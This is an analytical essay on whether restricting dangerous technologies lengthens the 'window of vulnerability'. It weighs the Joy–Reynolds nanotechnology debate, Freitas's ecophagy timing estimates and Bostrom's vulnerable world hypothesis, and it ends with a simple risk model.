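# The "window of vulnerability" argument: does restricting a technology lengthen exposure to its risks?

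## What the argument claims

The "window of vulnerability" argument is an objection to restricting dangerous technologies. People who make it agree that the technology is dangerous, but they argue that the means of doing harm tend to arrive before the means of protection. A rule that slows the whole field may therefore lengthen the period in which everyone is exposed, and so increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

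Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, made this argument in 2000 in a reply to Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy had proposed that researchers give up certain technologies altogether, including nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. Reynolds suggested that the problem may be too little technology rather than too much. Dangerous uses may have the advantage early on, he argued, but a mature technology can probably contain them. Limits of the kind Joy wanted could hold back the constructive technologies, "thus actually lengthening the window of vulnerability". Reynolds wrote the reply for IntellectualCapital.com, and the Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* reproduces the central passage. Foresight promotes nanotechnology, and Reynolds sat on its board.

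Reynolds returned to the idea in a column for *Popular Mechanics*, which Peterson quotes at some length in *Reynolds advocates faster nano/AI R&D for safety reasons*. The column probably dates from November 2009. The Foresight Institute published Peterson's post just after its reports from a Singularity University course, which a participant's blog, *SU Exec Program day 2* (2009), dates to that month. This time Reynolds claimed that, historically, destructive technologies usually seem to come sooner than constructive ones. "The slower we move, the longer that window may remain open," he wrote, and that leaves more time for "the evil, the unscrupulous or the careless". He concluded, "Faster, please." Peterson found this counterintuitive but possibly right.

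The window of vulnerability is the period in which a dangerous capability exists without adequate protection against it. It begins on the opening date, when the capability becomes available to someone who might misuse it or cause an accident with it. It ends on the closing date, when protection becomes adequate. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard rate of 1 per cent a year adds up to a chance of about 26 per cent over thirty years.

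The Foresight Institute's *Biowarfare & Bioterror* presents the window as already open. It states that terrorists could by then misuse biotechnology fairly easily, while effective biodefence was at least a decade away, even with a crash programme.

Dual-use knowledge and tools can serve both protection and harm. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, encountered this concern at the Singularity University course. *SU Exec Program day 2* records the question of what happens when terrorists can re-engineer viruses with the same capability that lets medical science disable them. Dual use makes the window argument persuasive because, if protective and dangerous research had nothing in common, a legislator could stop the dangerous research without affecting the protective work.

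### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The dangerous capability arrives before adequate protection, though protection does arrive eventually.
2. Between the opening date and the closing date, harm can strike at any time.
3. The restriction delays protection.
4. The restriction does not delay the danger, or reduce it, by as much.

Therefore the restriction raises the total chance of harm.

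The conclusion depends on premise 4. Suppose that without any restriction a danger would arrive in 2030 and protection in 2040, and that a restriction delays protection until 2043. If the danger still arrives in 2030, the window grows from ten years to thirteen. If the restriction also delays the danger by three years, the window runs from 2033 to 2043 and is still ten years long. If it delays the danger by five years, the window shrinks to eight. Protection is delayed by three years in all three cases, so that delay alone does not show that the window grows. Yet Reynolds relies almost entirely on it in the passage from 2000, where he says the limits slow the constructive technologies but does not mention their effect on the destructive ones.

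Reynolds's later formula, "the slower the longer", partly fills the gap, but only for certain kinds of slowness. Suppose that at the present pace the danger is ten years away and protection fifteen. If everyone works at half speed from now on, the danger arrives after twenty years and protection after thirty, so the window grows from five years to ten, and Reynolds is right. The effect of a complete five-year stop, followed by work at the old pace, depends on when it starts. If it ends before the danger arrives, it delays both dates by five years and leaves the window the same length. If it begins after the danger has arrived, it delays only the protection and lengthens the window by five years.

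The total risk depends on the hazard rate during the window as well as the window's length, which is why premise 4 includes the words "or reduce it". A restriction that keeps a dangerous tool out of most people's hands may lower that rate, and thirteen years at a low rate can be safer than ten at a high one.

Premise 1 also implicitly assumes that the window will eventually close. Reynolds makes this assumption when he expects a mature technology to contain its own dangerous uses. It may be false for some dangers. If adequate protection against a weapon never arrives, the window never closes, so delaying its opening does not lengthen it, and each year of delay adds a year of safety.

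"Faster, please" takes a further step. Even where a restriction would lengthen the window, it doesn't follow that the whole field should speed up, because that would also make the window open sooner. Someone who accepts all four premises could just as well call for more protection funding and no other changes.

### Does danger come first?

Reynolds supported his claim that danger generally precedes protection with two examples in *Popular Mechanics*: war rockets came before missile interceptors, and biological warfare came before antibiotics. He is right about the order in both cases, but neither example supports the argument as strongly as it appears to.

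A countermeasure to a particular weapon has to come after the weapon, or at least after the idea of it, so a list of weapons and their countermeasures will always show the danger coming first. The rocket example is more useful as support for premise 3, that restrictions delay protection, because an interceptor is itself a rocket and a ban on rocket research would have delayed it. The example doesn't support premise 4, because the same ban would also have delayed war rockets.

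Antibiotics are a better test, since physicians would have wanted them for ordinary infections even if no one had ever thought of germ warfare. But they cover only part of the danger. According to Reynolds and Kopel (2000), in *Wait a Nano-Second…*, the Soviet Union stockpiled anthrax and tularemia, which are bacterial diseases, and also bred smallpox for use as a weapon. Antibiotics don't work against smallpox, which is caused by a virus. A vaccine does protect against it, and physicians had been vaccinating people for generations before the Soviet programme began working on the disease.

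Protection against smallpox did not last, however. Once vaccination had eradicated the disease in nature, governments stopped routine vaccination, and the share of people with immunity fell. Reynolds and Kopel remark that the surviving stockpiles make the eradication a "rather contingent accomplishment". Antibiotics similarly protect less well against bacteria that have become resistant to them. The picture of a window that opens once and closes once is therefore a simplification, and for some technologies a poor one. The New Atlantis' *The Paradox of Military Technology* describes tanks and anti-tank weapons as a constant struggle between offence and defence. In August 2006 Israeli tanks in southern Lebanon ran into large numbers of advanced anti-tank rockets, and the article suggests that the advantage may have shifted against heavy armour. Here a newer weapon weakened protection that was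 already on the battlefield, although whether danger or protection came first depends on where one starts counting.

Some dangers never do the harm people expect, even during the window of vulnerability. Reynolds and Kopel give the example of the biological weapons that governments built during the Cold War but never used. They draw on Ed Regis's history *The Biology of Doom* and accept his explanation that political and cultural factors outweighed technical ones. This bears on premise 2, because harm could have struck at any time in those years, but the technology alone evidently did not determine the hazard rate. If politics and custom can keep the rate down, a treaty may help to do so too, which would count in favour of a restriction under premise 4.

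The technology may also never arrive, in which case the window never opens. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, described "assemblers", devices the size of a bacterium that would build objects by placing individual molecules, and admitted that the technology barely existed. Ball, in *Techno-pipe dreams*, looks back on the excitement over nanotechnology as a warning against taking Silicon Valley's promises on trust. A ban on assemblers in the intervening years would not have lengthened any window, because none had opened, and it would not have prevented a catastrophe either.

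"Danger comes first" is therefore a fair rule of thumb for specific countermeasures to specific weapons, but for anything broader the order has to be established case by case.

### Kinds of restriction

A restriction is any rule or agreement that stops, slows or limits the use of a technology, access to it or research on it. Restrictions on use, access and research each move the two dates differently.

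Ball quotes Joy as wanting to control dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The window argument is most plausible when that knowledge is dual-use, because restricting the research then also stops the people working on protection.

Restrictions on using a technology still allow research on it. In January 2003 the campaign group ETC called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials and a new global process for assessing their risks, The New Atlantis reported. Under that moratorium, scientists could have kept studying the materials, including how to make them safe. The moratorium might still have reduced protection, though less directly, if companies had cut their research once they had nothing to sell, or if the protective product was itself one of the new materials.

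Access restrictions allow some people to work with a technology and bar others. Reynolds considers several in his 2003 article, including export controls and the confinement of nanotechnology to the military. Their effect depends largely on who is allowed access. If a rule admits the people building defences and keeps out likely attackers, it delays the danger without delaying the protection, which is the reverse of what premise 4 requires. But a rule that admits only the military may shut out the civilian researchers on whom protection depends.

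A restriction's duration also matters. A permanent prohibition that everyone observed could keep the opening date from ever arriving, but if some people ignored it, the danger might still arrive while the closing date was delayed indefinitely. A temporary restriction delays dates, and its effect on the window depends on its timing, as with the five-year stop above. A conditional restriction allows work that meets certain requirements, or ends once a specified event has happened. If the condition is that adequate protection exists, the restriction is designed to last until the closing date. That works well if protective research can continue in the meantime. If the restriction blocks that research too, the condition may never be met, and the restriction would become permanent unintentionally.

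Even Reynolds, the argument's best-known advocate, does not object to all restrictions. In *Nanotechnology Research Must Be Supported*, he speaks well of the safety guidelines that scientists drew up for DNA research at a conference at Asilomar, and hopes for something similar in nanotechnology. He grants that some people had come to think the guidelines too strict, but says the guidelines let research continue. So he aims the argument at rules that would stop a field or slow it badly, and accepts rules about how to do the work safely.

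### Arguments often joined to it

Opponents of a restriction usually have more than one objection, and the window argument tends to appear alongside others. In their July 2000 article, Reynolds and Kopel attack Joy's proposal on several grounds without mentioning delayed protection. These objections are worth considering separately because one can fail without the others failing.

One objection to restricting a technology is that bans don't work. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied to Joy that the developments he feared were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Reynolds and Kopel add that small teams can do nanotechnology research in secret, on small budgets and in places that are hard to find. But if a ban has no effect on anyone's research, it delays neither the danger nor the protection, which contradicts the argument that it lengthens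 the window. The two objections are compatible only if people working on weapons continue in secret while people working on defences obey the law and stop. This is quite possible, but it needs separate evidence about who complies.

Another complaint is that a ban would forfeit benefits. Reynolds and Kopel list cheap space travel, cures for cancer and longer healthy lives. These losses belong in a full assessment of a restriction, but they would occur even if nanotechnology were perfectly harmless, so they are unrelated to how long people remain exposed to danger. They help to show that a restriction makes people less safe only where the forfeited benefit is itself a means of protection.

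The complaint closest to the window argument is that cheats gain an advantage. Once the law-abiding have given up a weapon, anyone who keeps working on it could be the only one to have it, and so has more reason to try. Reynolds and Kopel think that relinquishment would probably speed up destructive nanotechnology for this reason. If they are right, the restriction opens the window earlier, or raises the hazard rate by putting the capability in worse hands, even without delaying protection. Better inspection would address this complaint but not the window argument, because a ban that every laboratory obeyed could still lengthen the window if the danger already existed when the ban began.

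## Molecular nanotechnology and the proposal to give up research

Joy and Reynolds were arguing about the assembler, a machine that nobody had built. The American engineer Eric Drexler had described it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he took living things as proof that such machinery can work. In a passage that Reynolds quotes, Drexler points out that enzymes make and break the bonds between molecules, and that ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, follow instructions stored in DNA. An assembler would do similar work with materials that cells cannot handle, such as diamond. Reynolds expected the technology to yield devices that clear arteries and attack cancer cells, and a general-purpose synthesiser that turns a molecule drawn on a screen into a finished product within minutes.

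A single assembler the size of a bacterium could not build anything large in a reasonable time, so early proposals had it copy itself first. Thirty doublings would turn one machine into about a billion. This ability was also dangerous, because nothing would force a machine to stop if it could copy itself outdoors, using living matter as fuel and raw material. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a scenario soon called "gray goo". Writers had been voicing fears of runaway self-replicating machines since the 1910s, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle.

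Drexler at first kept quiet because, Reynolds recounts, he feared what the idea might lead to. He then realised that if he could think of it, so could other people, and later found that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier. Silence would have protected no one, so Drexler decided to try to steer the technology instead.

He warned that replicators could be impossible to stop "at least if we make no preparation". He proposed preparing an "active shield", which Joy describes as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. The shield would itself consist of nanotechnology, and it would attack dangerous replicators whether they had escaped from a laboratory or someone had released them on purpose. It would have to be working before the first attack. If the plan succeeded, the defence would be ready before the threat appeared, so there would be no window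 of vulnerability. But the plan also requires people to master the technology they fear before anyone who means harm does.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon. In the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler's chapters on the dangers and found the proposed safeguards naive. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) judged that the breakthrough leading to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

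Bill Joy was worried about genetic engineering and robotics as well as nanotechnology, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but one robot can become many. He also thought that far more people would be able to do the damage. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had generally required large-scale programmes. With the new technologies, small groups or individuals might need only knowledge.

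Joy rejected shields for two reasons. Drexler's shield might malfunction and attack the biosphere, much as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He also thought the technologies were "too powerful to be shielded against in the time frame of interest". He therefore saw relinquishment as the only realistic option.

Like Reynolds, Joy expected the dangers of nanotechnology to come before the protections, because he thought destructive uses much easier to create than constructive ones. But he denied that protection would follow in time. If he was right, a ban would sacrifice no useful protection.

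Joy offered little evidence for this crucial premise, relying mainly on an analogy with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who called the plan nonsense but suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, though developing it would also produce even worse weapons. Clarke's remark raises a problem for Joy's proposal. If a defence is possible but far off, holding back the dangerous technology until the defence is ready makes sense only if somebody keeps working on the defence. Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of the knowledge itself, and he made no exception for defensive research.

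He was more careful about enforcement. He wrote that verification gets harder as the forbidden work looks more like legitimate work, and that companies were pursuing these technologies for profit and often had trade secrets to protect. He expected inspections on an unprecedented scale and strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it. He cited the renunciation of biological weapons, first by the United States and then by treaty, as an encouraging precedent.

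### Reynolds on a ban

In a 2003 article, Reynolds responds to the practical side of Joy's proposal. He compares a ban on research, confinement of the technology to the military, and modest regulation of civilian work. He argues that a ban would have to stop research and development, because the basic ideas were already in circulation, and that it would run into four problems.

A ban would be hard to define because "nanotechnology" had no clear boundary. A narrow ban, say on building assemblers, would leave people free to do almost everything that leads up to an assembler, and only the final stages would move into secret. A broad ban would cover precision chip-making and much of biotechnology. Later use of the word supports this objection. In notes of a conversation with Drexler, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2015) recorded that "nanotechnology" by then often referred to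 largely unrelated work on materials and very small devices, so a law written against it in 2000 could have ended up regulating products such as coatings.

Nanotechnology research was also easy to conceal. Researchers worked with computers and with microscopes that can sense or move single atoms, and laboratories often built the microscopes themselves. Inspectors would have no enrichment plant to photograph and no unusual chemicals to trace. Reynolds accepts that tell-tale equipment would appear as the work matured, but he thinks a ban would have lost all credibility by then. This is a good reason not to delay a ban until that stage. It is a weaker objection to an early ban, because a secret project would still have to acquire the equipment at some point, and inspectors would already be looking for it.

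The third difficulty, bureaucracy, follows from the first two. If officials can't easily tell forbidden research from permitted research, they will want to approve anything near the border in advance. Honest laboratories would slow down while hidden ones carried on. This part of Reynolds's case comes closest to the window argument, since the honest laboratories are also the most likely to develop protection.

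Reynolds considers the biggest problem with a ban to be that it would have to be perfect. He says a ban that stopped 99.999 per cent of research but missed a few projects run by rogue states would probably do as much harm as the technology would have done, with none of its benefits. It might do more harm, because those states would have a monopoly and everyone else would lack the means to deploy countermeasures.

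Reynolds gives no calculation for the figure, which rests on the strong assumption that a hundred-thousandth of the world's research would produce a weapon about as soon as the whole field would have. People working in secret would lose most of the published results, trained colleagues and commercial suppliers that a new field needs. A ban that effective would surely delay the opening of the window, perhaps by decades, but Reynolds writes as if the date would not change. His assumption would be reasonable if only a few cheap steps remained. Yet he also says that the field's achievements by 2003 were mostly proofs of concept, which suggests that many difficult steps remained.

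The point about monopoly is stronger than the one about the percentage. A late discovery by one hostile government, with no defence anywhere, could be worse than an earlier discovery shared by many laboratories. How much worse depends on whether those laboratories would have found a defence, and Joy had said they would not.

Reynolds grants that confining the work to the military is less risky than a ban, because it would avoid complete helplessness. He still dislikes the idea, and cites the American system of atomic secrecy, under which some information was secret from the moment anyone discovered it. In 1953 a scientist who had left the weapons programme wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to say that he had been doing calculations at his own laboratory and to ask for a safe to keep them in. Because he had no security clearance, it had been illegal for him to create the information. Reynolds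 expects such absurdities to be more common with nanotechnology, where experiments are cheaper and knowledge is more widely spread. He adds that civilian technologies tend to be more robust than military ones because more people use them and find the faults.

### The regulation he preferred

Reynolds accepted that a moratorium on a specific part of nanotechnology might one day be appropriate, as it had been in early work on recombinant DNA. But he thought a general moratorium in 2003 would "more likely keep us in the dark than keep us safe". Even in a study commissioned by Greenpeace, researchers at Imperial College London called the proposed moratorium "unpractical and probably damaging".

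His doubts about strict rules draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who in a 1990 article described regulations that defeat their own purpose. Very severe rules may go unenforced. For example, American law demanded such strict control of toxic substances at work that the responsible agency had regulated only ten of them. A requirement to use the best available technology can discourage companies from inventing anything better, because they would then have to install it. Strict rules for new products can also keep older, dirtier ones in use. If new cars must be much cleaner, they cost more, so people drive their old cars for longer.

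The car example resembles the window argument because a rule against a new risk prolongs an existing one. The example works only because the new car is cleaner than the one it replaces. Reynolds says that new technologies are usually safer than old ones, but he and Joy disagreed about whether that would be true of an assembler. Sunstein's paradox gives a reason to fear delay when the new technology is the protective one, but it can't show that nanotechnology is protective.

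Reynolds wanted rules modelled on the Asilomar guidelines, which government later adopted. Laboratories would have to contain replicators and design them to depend on elements that do not occur in the natural environment. He thought export controls and licences for the riskiest work might help a little, but admitted that determined offenders would get round them, as bombers get round controls on explosives by mixing fertiliser with fuel oil. He put more trust in professional ethics, because colleagues notice misconduct that an official would miss. He also wanted safety built into the machines. Designers could encrypt a replicator's instructions so that a random error would produce nonsense, or limit the number of generations it could produce.

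The Foresight Guidelines, which came out of a 1999 workshop, contain several of these ideas. They rule out artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They also discourage designs that could evolve and would restrict the means of molecular manufacturing, where possible, to people who agreed to follow the guidelines. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes a related scheme from Drexler's first book, the "limited assembler", which would make approved products cheaply and in quantity. Neither the assembler nor its products could copy themselves.

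These are sensible precautions against accidents. But Reynolds himself says the real problem is abuse, and someone building a weapon won't follow the guidelines. He prefers a regime that keeps honest laboratories open because he expects them to be able to supply countermeasures when needed, but the article contains no programme for developing any.

### Freitas's calculation

Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out whether a defence against gray goo would have time to act. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he calls the scenario "ecophagy", the eating of the environment, and asks how fast it could happen.

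He assumed that the simplest machine capable of it would contain about 70 million atoms, roughly as much matter as the smallest living cell, and would need about 100 seconds to build a copy. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If every new part goes to work at once, the total mass after time *t* is

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the replication time. To use up the carbon in all living things, the mass must grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³². That takes 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds, which is a little over two hours.

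Several things would slow the machines down. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single release point would need about a month to cover the Earth, although an attacker with ten thousand well-spaced release points could reduce that to six hours. Sulphur is scarce in living matter, and the designs Freitas examined need so much of it that waiting for it could make replication take up to 41 times as long.

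The limit he relied on most was heat. Building things out of molecules releases energy, about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product by Drexler's estimate. The Earth sheds heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. For any temperature the replicators are willing to cause, there is therefore a maximum amount of waste heat they can release per second, and so a minimum time for the work. Most of the heat comes at the end, because the last doubling converts as much matter as all the earlier ones together. The shortest possible last doubling is

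t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

where E is the energy released in that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and S is the heat arriving from the sun. Freitas's model Earth starts at about 281 K.

| Temperature of the Earth's surface | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
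| 285 K (about 4°C of warming) | about 19 months | about 14 hours |
| 300 K | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

A fast attack would heat the planet conspicuously. To avoid notice, an attacker would have to hold the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas put near the threshold for immediate detection by climatologists, and the destruction would then take about 20 months. That estimate is, if anything, too short, because it covers only the last doubling, and by Freitas's rule of thumb the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long.

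Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect any such outbreak early enough for a defence. In one of his examples, however, the months of warning come after the outbreak has become very large. With the temperature held at 300 K, the heat limit begins to slow the replicators once they have converted 0.001 per cent of the biosphere, and converting the rest takes about seven months. That 0.001 per cent is already 50 million tonnes of machines. By his growth formula, and assuming no delay in spreading, the replicators would reach that mass in under two hours.

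The result is also very sensitive to the energy figure. Drexler thought that a sufficiently refined process might in theory release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would shorten the 19 months to 14 hours, as the table shows. Freitas replied that nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient, and that early machines would probably do no better than natural enzymes. His reply is reasonable for the early years of the technology, but less reassuring about the later ones unless defences improve at least as fast as the machines.

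Heat gives little warning of a variant Freitas called "gray dust". These replicators would float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. In the fastest case he considered, they would dim the sun by 1 per cent after 1.85 days and block it out completely after 2.0 days, so a defender who noticed the 1 per cent dimming would have about three and a half hours to respond. Better dust monitors might detect them sooner. Once the sky was dark, the replicators would be short of light and their growth would stop accelerating. Freitas proposed to clear them with defensive robots carrying fine nets. Launching 88 kilograms of these robots from each of a million sites could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. The robots would have to be in place already, because three and a half hours is far too short to invent, build and distribute them.

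Freitas argued that a defender has three advantages over an attacker whose machines are still multiplying. The defender can stockpile robots in advance, those robots need not spend effort on copying themselves, and it is generally easier to disable a complex machine than to build one. Once the attacking machines have stopped multiplying and begun to destroy, he wrote, only the first advantage, the stockpile, remains fully effective. His calculation makes a good case that defenders would often have time to act, but it assumes they would have defensive robots, which did not exist any more than the attacking machines did.

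### A narrow ban with defensive research

Freitas therefore called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves. The moratorium would not cover biological experiments, which had their own guidelines, or computer simulations, which he thought essential for preparing a defence. He also recommended continuous satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research programme to study possible attacks and develop countermeasures, including, eventually, defensive robots.

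The usual form of the window argument does not apply to this restriction, because the moratorium is meant to delay the dangerous machine but not the protective one. A rule can separate the two, since the defensive robots would ideally not copy themselves at all. However, a defender might eventually want to test the robots on a real replicator, which the moratorium would forbid building. Reynolds's objection to narrow bans also applies, as researchers could lawfully do most of the work that leads up to a foraging replicator, and someone could finish it in secret. Freitas's answer to secret projects was surveillance and a defence prepared in advance, so he did not need perfect compliance.

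Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, explicitly disagreed with Joy, arguing that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly hold back responsible groups working on defences. He quoted a 2000 article in which Reynolds claimed that because Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, German missiles later fell on London "rather than the other way around". One statute seems unlikely to have caused an outcome some seventy years later. The example also concerns the loss of a weapon more than the loss of a defence, because British rockets would have let Britain fire back, but nobody in 1944 could shoot down a ballistic missile in flight.

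In the same paper, Freitas compared molecular manufacturing with drugs, chemicals and aircraft, where the law treats mild and dangerous versions differently. For example, anyone may fly a kite, but treaties restrict intercontinental missiles. He would regulate the products of nanotechnology in the same way and ban the most dangerous outright. James Hughes of Trinity College, whom he cites as an ally, had argued in 2001 that the only safe and feasible course was to build the institutions and science needed to "monitor, regulate and respond". Hughes goes further than Reynolds, because professional ethics cannot supply the standing capacity needed to respond to a threat. Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance" of surviving, as Joy reports, but still preferred guidelines and oversight to a ban.

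Late in 2000, Joy told Freitas that a shield against ecophagy seemed so "outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it. By the end of 2003, however, he was saying that the technologies would not stop themselves and that it was necessary to "give the good guys a head start". Freitas read this as a concession. It is at least a different aim from relinquishment, since a head start implies that both sides are still developing the technology.

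### Why the dispute was never settled

Nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described. Joy allowed twenty years for the breakthrough, a period that ended in 2020. Reynolds expected nanotechnology to reach the market faster than biotechnology had, if research kept up its pace. Both men were too confident that the technology would arrive soon. Their predictions about bans and shields remain untested, because nobody has imposed a general ban or built a replicator that forages.

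Drexler himself came to think that self-replicating nanomachines were unnecessary. In an introductory letter to *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler 2006), he wrote that further study had led him to favor factories of desktop size or larger, whose tiny working parts stay fixed inside and don't need to copy themselves. He and Chris Phoenix had argued in 2004 that such factories would be simpler and safer, and that the law should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. If they were right, a ban on foraging replicators would barely hinder industry. It would also leave a large danger in place, since they thought ordinary weapons made in these factories would be easier to build than replicators and more attractive to armies.

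In the same letter, Drexler describes an informal restriction. He writes that fear of gray goo embarrassed the scientists who worked on coatings and small particles, and that molecular manufacturing became taboo in the United States for a decade. The organisers of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, invited no speakers on the subject and spent no money on it. Drexler was a party to this dispute, and his account is one-sided. If it is broadly right, the taboo probably delayed the danger and the defence together, since both depended on the same neglected research. It therefore did not necessarily lengthen the window.

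It is still unclear whether the technology is possible. Drexler reports that a committee of the US National Research Council examined his technical work in 2006 and found that quantities such as error rates and speed of operation could be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence. Freitas's timings depend on quantities like these. Open Philanthropy later looked into the field, under its newer name of atomically precise manufacturing, and was highly uncertain how to weigh the risks and benefits of speeding up its development.

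That uncertainty matters more for a general ban on the research than for a ban on foraging replicators alone. A general ban assumes that protection is out of reach. If that assumption is wrong, the ban may hold up the work that would end the exposure, and Reynolds's complaint is justified. A ban on foraging replicators alone makes sense whether Joy or Drexler was right about shields. If a shield is possible, its designers can carry on with nearly all of their work, and if it is impossible, delaying the replicators is still worthwhile. Such a ban can still fail because people cheat.

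## Weighing a delay against the risk it prevents

Joy and Reynolds disagreed about whether a defence would ever arrive, and neither had a way to compare the exposure a ban might add with the danger it might remove. A small model allows this comparison. It is too simple to predict anything, but it helps identify what someone has to believe to think that a restriction makes people safer.

### The exposure formula

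Suppose the window lasts L years and the hazard rate h stays constant. In any very short interval dt, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 1 − h dt. Multiplying these chances together over the whole window gives e^(−hL), so the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the window is

P = 1 − e^(−hL)

A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 9.5 per cent over a ten-year window. The total is slightly less than 10 per cent because the later years add risk only if the earlier ones have passed safely.

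A restriction can postpone the opening date by a years, postpone the closing date by b years, and multiply the hazard rate by k. A k of 0.4 means that each year of the window carries 40 per cent of the risk it would otherwise have carried. The new window lasts L + b − a years, and the chance of catastrophe becomes

P′ = 1 − e^(−kh(L + b − a))

The restriction therefore raises the risk when k(L + b − a) is greater than L. If L + b − a is zero or less, protection arrives no later than the danger, and there is no window.

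The table applies delays of ten years to a ten-year window with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year.

| Effect of the restriction | a | b | k | New window | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 years | 9.5% |
| Only protection slips | 0 | 10 | 1 | 20 years | 18.1% |
| Danger and protection slip equally | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 years | 9.5%, but ten years later |
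| Protection slips, and misuse becomes harder | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 20 years | 7.7% |

Reynolds had the 18.1 per cent case in mind, in which the restriction delays protection by ten years but does not delay the danger. The break-even value of k is then L/(L + b − a) = 10/20 = 0.5, so the restriction has to halve the hazard rate just to leave people no worse off.

That condition does not depend on the hazard rate, so two people who disagree widely about how dangerous a technology is can still agree on whether a restriction makes matters worse. They will disagree about how much worse. At a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay in protection raises the cumulative risk from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, and at 5 per cent a year it raises it from 39 per cent to 63 per cent.

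The window argument is strongest when the defence is nearly ready, because a given delay then lengthens the window by a larger proportion. If protection would have come two years after the danger, a ten-year delay in protection makes the window six times as long, and k has to fall to about 0.17 to compensate. If protection would have taken forty years, the same delay makes the window only a quarter longer, and a k of 0.8 is enough.

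The philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed with Reynolds about the order of events in nanotechnology but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he judged that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a global defence against it, so he expected a "period of vulnerability". He wanted governments to keep assemblers out of the wrong hands during that period by limiting their use, monitoring them closely and, as a last resort, using force against states that refused to cooperate. In the model's terms, he was counting on a very low k. But he also warned that a watertight ban would be extremely difficult to achieve, and that with self-replicating machines a single breach could be fatal.

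Counting the people a rule keeps out can give a misleading estimate of k. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from a technology of mass destruction that individuals could use by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether an unknown weapon would require one attacker or many thousands. If each power of ten is about equally likely, halving the supply of attackers helps only in the narrow range of cases where there were just enough of them. Similarly, a rule that halves the number of people able to build a weapon lowers k to 0.5 only if each of them adds the same small chance of catastrophe. If the rule excludes only people who would never have attacked anyone, k stays at 1.

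Assuming a constant hazard rate can also bias the comparison in either direction. Bostrom points out that a dangerous technology may at first need specialised equipment and years of training, and become usable by ordinary people only later. Suppose the hazard rate starts at zero and climbs steadily to 2 per cent a year by the tenth year. The average is still 1 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe over ten years remains 9.5 per cent. But if protection arrives ten years late and the rate keeps climbing to 4 per cent, the chance rises to 33 per cent, rather than the 18.1 per cent a constant rate would give, and the break-even k is 0.25. If partial protections such as stockpiles and better detection instead bring the rate down year by year, the later years of a longer window add less risk than the earlier ones.

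### Windows that never close

Reynolds assumed that the window would eventually close, but Bostrom's 2019 paper allows that it may not. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn contains at least one. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

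Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The period of vulnerability would begin when somebody discovered the method. It would end when protection became reasonably affordable, or when people lost the ability to make the bombs. If neither ever happened, the world would be permanently vulnerable. Bostrom suggests that there may be no technology that protects against real nuclear weapons.

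If no shield is possible, as Joy assumes, L is infinite. Any constant hazard rate, however small, then makes catastrophe certain eventually, so restrictions have to be compared over a fixed period. Suppose the danger arrives in year ten of the next hundred. Ninety years at 1 per cent a year gives a 59 per cent chance of catastrophe. Postponing the danger by ten years reduces this to 55 per cent. Cutting the hazard rate to 0.4 per cent a year, without delaying the danger, reduces it to 30 per cent. Over a long period, a lasting cut in the hazard rate therefore reduces the risk far more than a moderate delay does.

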